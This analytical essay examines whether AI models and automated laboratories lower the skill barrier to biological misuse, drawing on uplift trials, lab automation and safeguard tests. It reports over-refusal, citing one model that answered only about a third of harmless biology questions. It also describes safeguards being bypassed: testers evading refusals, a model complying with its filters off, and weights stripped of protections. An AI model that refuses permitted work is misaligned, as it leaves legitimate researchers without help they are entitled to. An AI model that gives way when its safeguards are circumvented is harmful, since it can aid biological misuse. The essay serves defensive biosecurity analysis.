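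The evidence behind these joint judgements comes mostly from biology. All the automated risk tests for Mythos 5.1 concerned biology, as did both of Anthropic's uplift trials for Mythos Preview. A joint threshold still makes sense as a precaution, since a company can protect against both kinds of misuse as soon as either looks possible. It is less helpful for concluding that a model is safe, because reassuring results in biology may not hold in chemistry. Gupta and colleagues found that results differed between fields and concluded that developers must evaluate each field separately.

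AISI's testers often found it much easier to get past a model's safeguards on other subjects than on biological misuse. This is a reason not to assume that safeguards designed for biology work equally well elsewhere. But the other subjects include more than chemistry, so the finding doesn't show how well companies protect against chemical misuse.

### What carries over, and what a chemistry trial should test

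Findings about how people use models probably carry over, because these findings depend more on the user than on the subject. A beginner who can't tell good advice from bad in biology is unlikely to manage it in chemistry, and a much-improved plan can still contain a mistake that ruins it. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and yield figures that were guesses. Such errors could be especially harmful in chemistry, where so much depends on amounts.

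The sizes of the effects don't carry over. The gains that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer-based tasks, and that Hong and colleagues estimated for bench work, depend on the tasks they chose. The SecureBio scientists based their estimates of how long skills take to learn on experience in biology. Nobody has comparable figures for how many chemistry beginners would succeed with only the internet, so nobody can say how much a model could raise that number.

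Researchers could get those figures from harmless tasks, such as growing pure crystals of table salt or separating the colours in food dye. They could randomly assign beginners and trained chemists to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone. Each person would also do a simple biology task, so that any difference between the fields could not come from testing different people.

The scoring should cover whether each person produced a crystal, how pure it is, how much they made, and whether they can get the same result several times in a row. Participants could then make a batch ten times as large, to show whether the model helps with scaling up. The researchers could also give everyone a thermometer that reads slightly wrong, and record who notices and whether the model prompted them to check.

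The researchers could test whether quick results make a model more useful by telling some participants the purity of their crystals within the hour and making others wait a week. If the model helped only the participants who got quick results, that would suggest that slow feedback limits its value in biology too.

Supervisors would have to step in whenever someone was about to get hurt. A beginner working alone would have nobody to stop them, so the researchers should record every intervention and count it as a result. This would avoid the problem that experts' help caused in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

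## Can laboratory automation stand in for hands-on skill?

An automated laboratory could run experiments for someone who lacks the hands-on skill to do them, much as a baker makes a cake for a customer who can't bake. When GPT-5.4 helped to improve a chemical reaction, for instance, Molecule.one's robots ran thousands of reactions that nobody had to mix by hand. The machines and the people who run them supply the know-how, so the user doesn't need to acquire it.

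How much skill the user needs depends on who or what carries out the model's instructions. In the Cambridge trial, models only advised beginners, who did all the handling themselves. In a study by OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 directed trained staff. At AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a model directed instruments.

| Arrangement | Who or what does the handling | Who needs hands-on skill | Example |
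|---|---|---|---|
| A model advises a person | The user | The user | The Cambridge trial |
| A model directs trained staff | Scientists or technicians | The staff | GPT-5 and Red Queen Bio |
| A model directs instruments | Robots | The people who set up, stock and repair the robots | AutoDNA |

When trained staff or robots succeed, that isn't evidence of what the person typing the requests could do at the bench.

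### GPT-5 and a standard cloning procedure

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt to improve a routine way of cloning DNA, which means joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy the result. The scientists used a harmless gene for a glowing protein. For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations in each of five rounds. The scientists tested them, counted the bacterial colonies and gave GPT-5 the best results before the next round. They answered its clarifying questions but offered no ideas. For the step that gets the DNA into the bacteria, GPT-5 proposed 13 variations in a single round, and the scientists kept the best one.

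The two improvements together produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. The joining step improved only 2.6-fold over five rounds in which GPT-5 learned from results. Most of the gain came from the other step, which improved 36-fold after a single batch of suggestions. The scientists first tested each variation only once, and many of the best joining reactions did less well when repeated. The final figures are more reliable because they come from three repeats.

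The 36-fold gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria. Biologists usually avoid this kind of handling because they consider the cells fragile, but the cells tolerated it well. GPT-5 gave experts useful advice that went against their habits, though researchers had already reported a similar idea.

The study doesn't show uplift to beginners, because the scientists who took part already knew how to handle the cells and could make the standard procedure work. The 79-fold gain doesn't measure uplift for the scientists either, because no comparison group tried to improve the procedure without GPT-5. Greater efficiency mainly helps people who want huge collections of DNA variants. It might give a clumsy beginner more room for error, but it wouldn't prevent them from choosing the wrong pieces of DNA, as many beginners did in the Cambridge trial. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates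 ability to do novel lab work*, Miles Wang of OpenAI called the result a novel improvement but "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology".

Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, also built a robot that follows instructions in plain English. They had it try the standard method and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as human scientists did, but the improved method beat the standard one by a similar factor, 2.13 with the robot and 2.39 with the scientists. A loss that affects both methods equally doesn't change this ratio. The robot was good enough to show which method was better, but it hadn't matched the scientists' somatic skill. OpenAI lists the nuances of handling cells by hand among the things it still has to improve.

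### Typing a request at AutoDNA

At AutoDNA, models also plan the experiment and write the code that runs the machines. The Shanghai team published its results in Nature in November 2026. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) described an earlier version in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*.

A user types a request in ordinary language. One AI agent plans a procedure while others search the scientific literature and check which supplies are in stock. Another agent turns the plan into code, and yet another schedules the instruments, runs the experiment and reports the results. If the results are disappointing, the agents suggest why, revise the procedure and try again.

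The agents can do this because the system uses each instrument's technical documents to break down what it does into simple commands. For a kitchen oven, the commands might be "set temperature" and "start", each with a sentence describing what it does. When the team removed these descriptions, the agent wrote only vague code that no machine could run.

In one demonstration, AutoDNA tested samples for particular genetic sequences and got the same positive and negative results as people working by hand. The agent added a step to close the tubes before heating them, which the request had not mentioned. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for making automated laboratories safer, warns that biological procedures often contain implicit knowledge that AI systems may miss. Here the agent supplied some of that knowledge, although closing a tube to keep its contents from drying out is a very common precaution.

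Wu and colleagues present AutoDNA as a service for non-experts, but a beginner would not have written the request used in this demonstration. It specified the technique, how often to take a reading, and the value above which a sample counts as positive. A user who knew only that she wanted to test some samples would have left these choices to the agents, and the demonstration doesn't show how well the agents would have made them.

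AutoDNA also improved a method of building DNA one letter at a time. The average yield per letter rose from 93 per cent to nearly 98 per cent, similar to what human scientists had reported. Because losses multiply with each added letter, this gain raises the share of complete eight-letter strands from about 56 per cent (0.93⁸) to about 83 per cent. But most genes are hundreds or thousands of letters long.

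The longest demonstration stored a message in DNA and read it back. In the earlier version, this took 163 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 steps, and people only had to restock supplies. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a Chinese news report on the Nature paper, gives the final figure as 11,382 hardware operations and says that AutoDNA recovered the message exactly. This is good evidence that models can coordinate many machines over a long experiment. Somebody still has to be available to repair the machines, because equipment that failed once in every 1,000 operations would fail about 11 times in a run of that length.

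### The know-how that staff supplied

AutoDNA was only partly autonomous. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. All the demonstrations used DNA or RNA. None involved handling living cells or animals, so they left out cell culture, where hands-on practice matters a lot. Turner also notes that the Nature paper doesn't measure how much the system would help a novice.

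A project at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, shows in more detail what staff contribute. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein without living cells. Software rejected any design the equipment couldn't run, and robots tested 29,527 recipes in six months. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the lowest published cost.

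Smith and colleagues say that people mostly just prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies. But early in the project, repeats of the same recipe gave very different results. GPT-5 flagged this in its notes, and the staff fixed it by changing several stock solutions so that the machines could measure them accurately and nothing would settle out. They also tested the new solutions by hand. The typical variation between repeats then fell to 17 per cent. Such troubleshooting is close to the expert end of the SecureBio scientists' scale of laboratory skills.

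Later the staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every recipe. Performance jumped in the next round, but GPT-5 had gained internet access and a paper on the previous record at the same time. The result therefore can't show how much of the jump was due to GPT-5 and how much to better ingredients.

Someone also has to judge whether a result is real. The A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported in a 2023 paper that it had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned it, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Those researchers had the expertise to doubt the result, but a beginner who received the same output from a remote laboratory would probably have accepted it.

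People may need to do less of this work. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that stores experts' corrections for use in later runs. If it works well, an expert has to correct a particular mistake only once. DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室* (2026) describes a University of Toronto team's proposal for a "self-building laboratory", in which AI makes its own computer model of the laboratory before running a real chemistry experiment. This would reduce setup work, one of the main things people still do.

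### Does automation remove the barrier or move it?

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, argues that capable models and remote laboratories together make it easier for non-experts to run sophisticated experiments, and that current biosecurity policy doesn't address this. Turner agrees that automation can reduce the tacit knowledge a user needs. Automation can therefore lower the barrier for the person requesting an experiment.

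The usual reply is that a customer who no longer needs hands-on skill instead needs the agreement of whoever controls the equipment. A laboratory can ask what an order is for and refuse it.

Cloud laboratories, which customers use remotely, are the obvious option for someone without equipment, but getting one to agree to run an experiment is currently hard. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 forum post, counts only a handful that outside scientists can use, though a manager at one cloud laboratory told The Guardian that researchers' experiments are now "delocalized". One of the handful reportedly charges more than $250,000 a year. Each has its own specialised software, and customers have to adapt their experiments to the machines with help from staff, who ask about the experiment and its purpose. This effort is worthwhile mainly for people who want to repeat a procedure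 many times, as in the Ginkgo project, and much less so for a small, unusual experiment.

These market conditions could change quickly. High prices and awkward software keep casual users away, but companies have a commercial incentive to lower the prices and improve the software. If models learn to do the adaptation themselves, as AutoDNA's agents already do for its own instruments, customers may talk to staff less. Companies would then have to deliberately make the checks that they now make while helping customers.

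The reply also depends on the user and the operator being different people. A simple robot for measuring liquids can cost about $16,000, and free software exists to control it. Someone who buys one has no outside operator to satisfy, but nobody to keep it working either. The forum post's author warns that such robots can use only a limited range of instruments and don't remove the need to understand biology, and suggests that frustrated owners may wish they had just learned to pipette. For now, people who avoid depending on an operator have to supply much of the operator's know-how themselves. They would need less of it if cheap equipment could set itself up and diagnose its own faults.

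### Checking the purpose as well as the equipment

AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation before running it, which can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in place. An experiment that nobody should do can still pass this test. Turner quotes a commentary on the Nature paper in which James Zou writes that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and calls for screening experiments before they run. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that a device that stops a robot can't stop a model from giving out harmful information. An automated laboratory therefore needs safeguards on both the model and the machines.

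Some operators already have relevant controls. Emerald Cloud Lab verifies its users' identities and checks their commands against the experiments it has authorised, according to *Safe-SDL*. But *Cloud labs and other new actors in the biotechnology ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) found that new biotechnology companies often know little about their duties under export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* cites a proposal for cloud laboratories to check customers' identities and form a security consortium, as companies that make DNA to order have done. Voluntary rules only cover companies that join, and a customer and a laboratory may be in different countries with different laws.

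Researchers also disagree about how closely people should watch the experiments. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, whom Turner also quotes, worries that AutoDNA's users can't keep track of what it is doing. Haibo Chen, one of its creators, says AutoDNA would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise recommends human approval at critical stages and permanent records, and describes current controls on AI-run laboratories as weak.

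Nobody could sensibly approve every action in a run like AutoDNA's earlier storage run, which averaged about one step a minute, day and night, for almost a week. A person could approve the overall plan and any major change to it, but agents that revise their own procedures may make many small changes, and the reviewer needs to know which ones matter. Turner therefore wants evaluators to test the complete system, including what its users can get it to do and whether its screening recognises experiments it should stop.

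## Under which conditions would a model lower the barrier to misuse?

A language model can coach someone well in the laboratory without making misuse any easier, because a project needs more than coaching. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that information usually matters early in a long chain of work, and that the later stages take specialised skills, a laboratory and materials. The models they reviewed are long out of date. But Peppin and colleagues also knew of no experiment linking better access to information with success at the later stages. The Cambridge trial has since filled part of that gap, but only for single tasks in a stocked laboratory.

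A model lowers the barrier for a particular person only if seven conditions all hold. The table illustrates them with someone who has never baked and wants to make a tiered wedding cake.

| Condition | What it means for the cake |
|---|---|
| Know-how is what holds the person back | She has an oven, money and a free week, but doesn't know how to make a cake that stands up |
| The advice is right often enough | The model's mistakes are few or small enough for the cake to survive them |
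| The user can act on the advice and notice errors | She can spread icing, and can tell that a sponge is raw |
| Feedback arrives in time | She finds out that the sponge is raw before she ices it |
| The user has time, equipment and materials | Her oven is big enough and the wedding isn't tomorrow |
| Safeguards do not stop the help | The model answers her questions, as it always would about cake |
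| The steps fit together | The tiers are ready on the same day and the bottom one can carry the rest |

### When every step has to work

Suppose a harmless project has *n* steps, all of which must succeed. If *p*₁ is the chance of success at the first step, *p*₂ at the second and so on, the chance of finishing is *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ. With five steps at 0.5 each, *P* is about 3 per cent. If a language model raises two of the steps to 0.9, *P* roughly triples to about 10 per cent, but about nine people in ten still fail.

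Now suppose one of the other steps has only a 1 per cent chance of success, perhaps because large ovens are very hard to find. The model's help still triples *P*, but only from 0.06 to 0.2 per cent. A trial that tested only the two improved steps would find the same risk ratio in both cases, so even an accurate ratio would not show how likely anyone is to finish.

Unmet conditions have different effects. A missing oven stops the project with or without a model, while a refusal only removes the model's help and returns the person to 3 per cent, not zero.

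Multiplying the success rates for each step gives the correct overall rate if each figure is the chance of passing a step among people who have passed all the earlier ones. But the figures usually come from separate tests, and multiplying those assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. In reality, some people are good at most things. If half the people have a 90 per cent chance at each of five steps and the other half have 10 per cent, the average at each step is 50 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives an overall success rate of about 3 per cent, but about 30 per cent of people would finish.

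In the Cambridge trial, multiplying the success rates on the three core tasks would predict two or three finishers, but nine finished.

Repeated attempts change the figures even more. Someone who gets three independent tries at a step with a 50 per cent chance of success will pass it 87.5 per cent of the time, and with three tries at each of the five steps she will finish about 51 per cent of the time. But she has to know which step failed. If she finds out only at the end, she must start again, and three complete attempts give her about a 9 per cent chance of finishing. In this example, being able to spot and repeat a failed step helps much more than advice that raises the chance of success at two steps to 90 per cent. Real attempts are rarely independent, though, because someone who misunderstands a recipe will probably misunderstand it the next time too.

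The number of people trying matters too. If 20 people each have a 3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47 per cent, and at 10 per cent each it is 88 per cent. A single success could be enough to do serious harm, so even a low chance per person can be dangerous when many people try. If a model raised each person's chance from 3 to 10 per cent and also doubled the number of people who tried, the expected number of successes would rise about sixfold. Nobody knows whether models lead more people to try. Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, notes that AI might also change people's motives by influencing how useful or necessary biological weapons seem.

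### Is know-how what holds people back?

The history of weapons programmes is the best support for this condition, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others trace many delays in those programmes to missing know-how. But the programmes usually lacked other things too, and most people who could do harm don't want to.

Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have both the skills and the access to materials needed to make a harmful biological agent. That figure combines two conditions, so it can't show which is scarcer. American universities alone award more than four times as many biology degrees every year. Either the estimates assume much more skill than a degree provides, or most graduates lack access to the materials.

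It is fairly safe to conclude that know-how has limited some projects, but not that it is the main limit for any particular person today. It can also stop being the main limit. Once a model has raised the chance of success at two of the five steps to 0.9, making those two steps certain would raise *P* only from about 10 to 12.5 per cent, and the person would gain more from help with something else.

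### Is the advice good enough to follow?

Leading models have scored higher than human experts on SecureBio's biology tests. But the Cambridge transcripts contain plenty of wrong advice, and even the newest models often choose badly when an expert hasn't already picked out the relevant details.

How accurate a model's advice must be depends on how many decisions the user has to get right. If a project involves 20 decisions and any mistake would make it fail, a user following advice that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of getting them all right. With advice that is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance is 82 per cent. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make a large difference over a long project. Most real mistakes don't make a project fail, so the required accuracy is lower in practice.

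Models are also getting better at understanding physical work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a group that tracks AI progress, reports that scores on a test about assembling IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. The test is small, with 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, and involves no physical assembly. Still, working out from a photograph what has gone wrong is much of the help a beginner needs in the lab.

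Progress in biology is less even. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found both gains and losses in OpenAI's newest model compared with earlier ones. Overall, this condition probably holds for common, well-documented procedures but is much more doubtful for unusual ones.

### Can the user act on it and learn from mistakes?

Even perfect advice is useful only to someone who can carry it out. Sundaram argues that the value of AI depends partly on the user's "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in outside knowledge and use it.

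Eukaryote Writes Blog gives an example from ordinary science. The blogger already worked in a laboratory but could not get a routine cell culture to grow. The cause might have been the cells, the liquid they grew in, contamination, the temperature or the timing. The blogger ran out of ideas and went back to growing bacteria. A model could have suggested which cause to check first, but somebody would still have had to recognise its signs.

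Over half the Cambridge participants who had only the internet learned to culture cells. Most capable people can probably act on advice about basic techniques. It is far less certain that they can notice when the advice is wrong, especially when the problem is new to them.

A learner also has to notice an error early enough to fix it, which is harder when each attempt takes weeks or months. Someone learning to make a slow-ripening cheese could try several versions at once, but would need more milk and space. Sundaram calls the move from design to physical testing a "pinch point", because planning can't remove the need for repeated tests.

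Timely feedback is one of the easiest conditions to judge for a particular task, because people who do the work know how long it takes to see a result.

### Time, equipment and materials

A model can suggest substitutes for missing equipment but can't supply them. The public bench trials gave participants everything they needed, so they don't show how hard those things are to obtain. Automated laboratories can replace some equipment and handling, but using one requires money and the operator's agreement.

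Shortages also increase the know-how a project needs. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that export controls force secret programmes to buy from several sources, and what they buy may not work well together. Staff then have to do more experiments, which expose other gaps in their knowledge. Models might offset part of this extra difficulty, so materials and know-how are not entirely separate barriers.

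### Do safeguards stop the help?

The answer depends heavily on the model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models from ten developers on dangerous biology questions. Their refusal rates ranged from below 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

Strict safeguards also block legitimate users. BioTIER includes harmless biology questions, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of them until early November 2026, when the share jumped to about 57 per cent. The results of a test at launch can therefore soon be out of date.

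Testing before launch is still useful. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when its outer layer of filters was switched off, though versions with the full safeguards always refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of the requests.

These are closed models, so the developer can monitor users, add filters or withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the connection strengths it learned in training, so anyone can download the model and change it. Users can then remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Even without such changes, the best open-weight model in the BioTIER study refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions.

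Safeguards on closed models therefore protect mainly against abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far an open-weight model lags by looking up when a public closed model first reached its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

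Open models may be further behind closed models than public tests indicate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are less likely to be in the training data. Unreleased closed models may be even further ahead.

These figures don't measure laboratory know-how. But they are all under a year, and the models in the Cambridge trial date from mid-2025, so today's best open-weight models have probably overtaken them in general ability. Safeguards on closed models can no longer reliably keep a beginner from learning what those older models could teach. They probably delay access to newer abilities by several months.

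The delay may be longer for someone working alone, because a home computer has far too little computing power to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). However, companies can run it for other people, and they decide which safeguards to add.

### Could developers leave out the dangerous knowledge?

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer might instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot did something similar with hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for the previous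 model, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

The cuts probably achieved so little for two reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with a lot of further training, so cuts to that training would not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on programming, a skill Moonshot was trying to improve in the model.

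Results in biology look better when developers filter the training data from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained small language models without text about potentially dangerous biology. The models did poorly on proxy questions for dangerous knowledge, and this effect survived more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as earlier safeguards. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, while its useful abilities stayed intact.

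Filtering training data can't be the only safeguard in biology, because *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it gets from elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) studied specialised protein models, not chatbots. Filtering removed the targeted abilities and largely spared the others, but the effect didn't necessarily last after further training.

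Tacit knowledge is harder to filter out of a model than dangerous facts, because keeping cells healthy, spotting contamination and working out why an experiment failed are the same skills in a vaccine laboratory as in a weapons programme. A developer could not remove them without making the model much less useful to students and medical researchers. Filtering suits the parts of biology that few people have a good reason to ask about, but the model would keep most of its ability to coach someone through laboratory work.

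### Can the steps become one project?

Someone who can carry out each step of a project may still fail to combine them into a working whole. Biological work is especially vulnerable to this because every new stage is another chance for contamination. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that both the American and the Soviet weapons programmes at times had contamination problems they could not overcome, despite their trained staff.

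A model can help plan the order of work and remind someone what the next stage will require. AutoDNA's agents coordinated thousands of operations in a single run, though people had set up the instruments. There is no comparable evidence for a person following a model's advice, because the Cambridge trial deliberately kept its tasks separate. This condition has the least direct evidence for or against it.

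### Beginners, trained people and organised groups

The same model can help different people with different conditions. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* distinguishes raising the "floor" (what novices can do) from raising the "ceiling" (what experts can do). The table below applies the seven conditions to three broad types of user. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and individuals will differ.

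| | Conditions that often hold already | Conditions most likely to bind | Where a model could help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Time to practise | Acting on advice, noticing errors, getting equipment, joining the steps | Learning basic techniques and common remedies |
| Trained individual | Acting on advice and noticing errors within their own field | Know-how from other fields, joining the steps alone | Standing in for missing specialists |
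| Organised group | Time, money, equipment and a range of skills | Sharing know-how and joining the steps, particularly under secrecy | Planning, and finding faults across different kinds of work |

Safeguards also affect these users differently. A beginner probably depends most on a ready-made service, whose operator can refuse to help. A well-funded group can run an open-weight model itself, and a state may be able to train its own. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a RAND study that compares six types of attacker, from individuals with few resources to advanced states. The RAND analysts think withholding information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training. They think these measures mostly can't stop a state programme, so other countries have to deter it.

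*Who Should We Fear More* uses a chain of independent steps to compare weak and powerful actors. It assumes that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones, but that powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step. Under these assumptions, a biological event is more likely to come from a powerful actor. If the chain has fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

The number of steps in a task strongly affects whether beginners or experts produce most of the successes. Suppose there are 1,000 home bakers for every professional, and that home bakers succeed at each step half the time and professionals 90 per cent of the time. If a cake takes five steps, home bakers produce about 53 successful cakes for every one made by a professional. If it takes 12, professionals produce slightly more than home bakers. A model that lets beginners skip steps, or an automated laboratory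 that does several at once, could therefore shift the risk towards less skilled people even if it made nobody better at any single step.

A model that improves only some of the steps can raise a beginner's chance of success by a larger factor but a trained person's by more percentage points. Suppose a beginner has a 20 per cent chance of success at each of five required steps and a trained person has 70 per cent. If a model raises two of the beginner's steps to 50 per cent and two of the trained person's to 90 per cent, the beginner's chance of finishing rises about sixfold, from 0.03 to 0.2 per cent, while the trained person's rises by about two-thirds, from 17 to 28 per cent. Helping one trained person who tries therefore adds as many expected successes as helping about 65 beginners who try. Which group adds more to the danger depends on how many people in each would try, and nobody has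 a reliable estimate of that.

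## What evidence would show that the barrier had fallen?

The barrier to misuse would have fallen for a group of people if they could complete a whole project with a language model that similar people could not complete without one. Nobody could ethically run that comparison with a real weapon, so companies and governments rely on five weaker kinds of evidence. The table ranks them roughly by how much a positive result would show about practical capability.

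| Evidence | What a positive result means | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|
| Expert impressions | Informed people see a danger worth testing | Experts see little danger, though they may misjudge beginners or newer models |
| Benchmark scores | The model can produce good answers, which a user may or may not be able to apply | The model probably can't coach people well on those tasks, unless it refused or the testers prompted it badly |
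| Paper exercises | People plan better with the model | The model adds little to planning, if the exercise was large enough to tell |
| Bench trials | People do the tested laboratory work better with the model | The model adds little to that work, if the trial was large enough to tell |
| Observed misuse | Somebody tried, and the records may show what the model contributed | Nobody was caught, perhaps because nobody was looking in the right place |

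Observed misuse is at the bottom of the table because only it can show what people who intend harm manage to do. But by the time a success is confirmed, it might be too late to prevent the harm, and a case without a comparison group can't show what the person would have managed with only a search engine.

Expert impressions rank lowest, partly because experts have been badly wrong. The virologists who forecast the results of the Cambridge trial greatly overestimated how many beginners would finish. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Because that figure combines both answers, it doesn't show how many thought AI already raises the risk.

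Users can misjudge a model's help too, since they may find it indispensable for writing a plan that probably wouldn't work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from two 16-hour planning exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have done the task in time without the model, but no report had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

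### Why failing a test can show more than passing it

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model would greatly help beginners with laboratory work. A model that helpful would do well on a written exam, say, 95 per cent of the time, but a model of little practical help might also do well, say, 70 per cent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, a fail should lower the reviewer's estimate from 20 to 4 per cent, while a pass should raise it only to about 25 per cent.

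Benchmarks were more useful when models did badly on them. As METR points out, until recently companies could use below-expert scores to help rule out danger. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, but a high score is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with a model's help.

A good bench trial could change the reviewer's mind much more. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a large benefit if there is one, and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if there isn't. A positive result would raise the reviewer's estimate from 20 per cent to about 82 per cent, and a negative one would lower it to under 3 per cent. But if the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting the benefit, as the Cambridge trial had for a doubling of the odds, a negative result would lower the estimate only to about 14 per cent.

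A trial may also find no uplift because the barrier was already low. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think, though eight people doing easy tasks can't establish that. Still, if nearly everyone succeeds without a model, there is little room for a model to help, so trials need to report the success rate without a model as well as the difference between the groups.

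### What Anthropic found on its own platform

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had made such evidence public before. Three cases mainly concerned viruses and two mainly toxins. Everyone involved had got around Anthropic's limits on where people may use its models.

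None of these users were beginners. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. All five projects were "dual-use", meaning the same work could help treat a disease or cause one. Anthropic also says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats made possible by Claude.

The help varied a lot. In one case, Anthropic's filters restricted a researcher's most sensitive work to its weakest models, which mostly gave what the company calls clerical assistance with data analysis and study design, and Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited. In another, the newer Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. That could save a scientist weeks of writing, but anyone who can carry out the proposed work already has the know-how a beginner lacks. The cases are evidence that trained people want to use these models for sensitive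 research, but much weaker evidence about the tacit knowledge barrier.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying that "it is not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme. All of it concerned diseases or agents that are current public health threats, he said, and a military institute may study infections to protect its own troops. Evading access controls could be a sign of secrecy, or it could mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. To decide between these explanations, Koblentz would look at the researchers' publications, their funding, their institution and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme, little of which a chat transcript contains.

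Anthropic's findings also depend on where it looked. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it identified about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search will find professional scientists and miss a lone beginner. Anthropic also cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. The absence of beginners from its report is therefore not very reassuring.

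Better evidence that the barrier had fallen would be a case in which an untrained person completed laboratory work they had previously failed at, with notebooks and transcripts showing which problems the model solved. Investigators could then at least compare the person's work before and after using the model, though practice alone might explain some of the improvement.

### A more decisive trial

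Researchers could learn much of this from a harmless project instead. For example, they could ask participants to isolate one strain of bacteria from a yoghurt culture, show that it is pure, and use it to make three batches of yoghurt with the same acidity. Each stage would use the product of the previous one, so contamination on the first day could spoil the final yoghurt, an effect the Cambridge trial could not measure.

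The project should also get harder as it goes on. Otherwise the trained participants would all finish, leaving no room for the model to help them. In the last stage, participants could try to work out why a batch failed after the organisers secretly changed one ingredient. This requires the kind of judgement that the SecureBio scientists think takes years to acquire.

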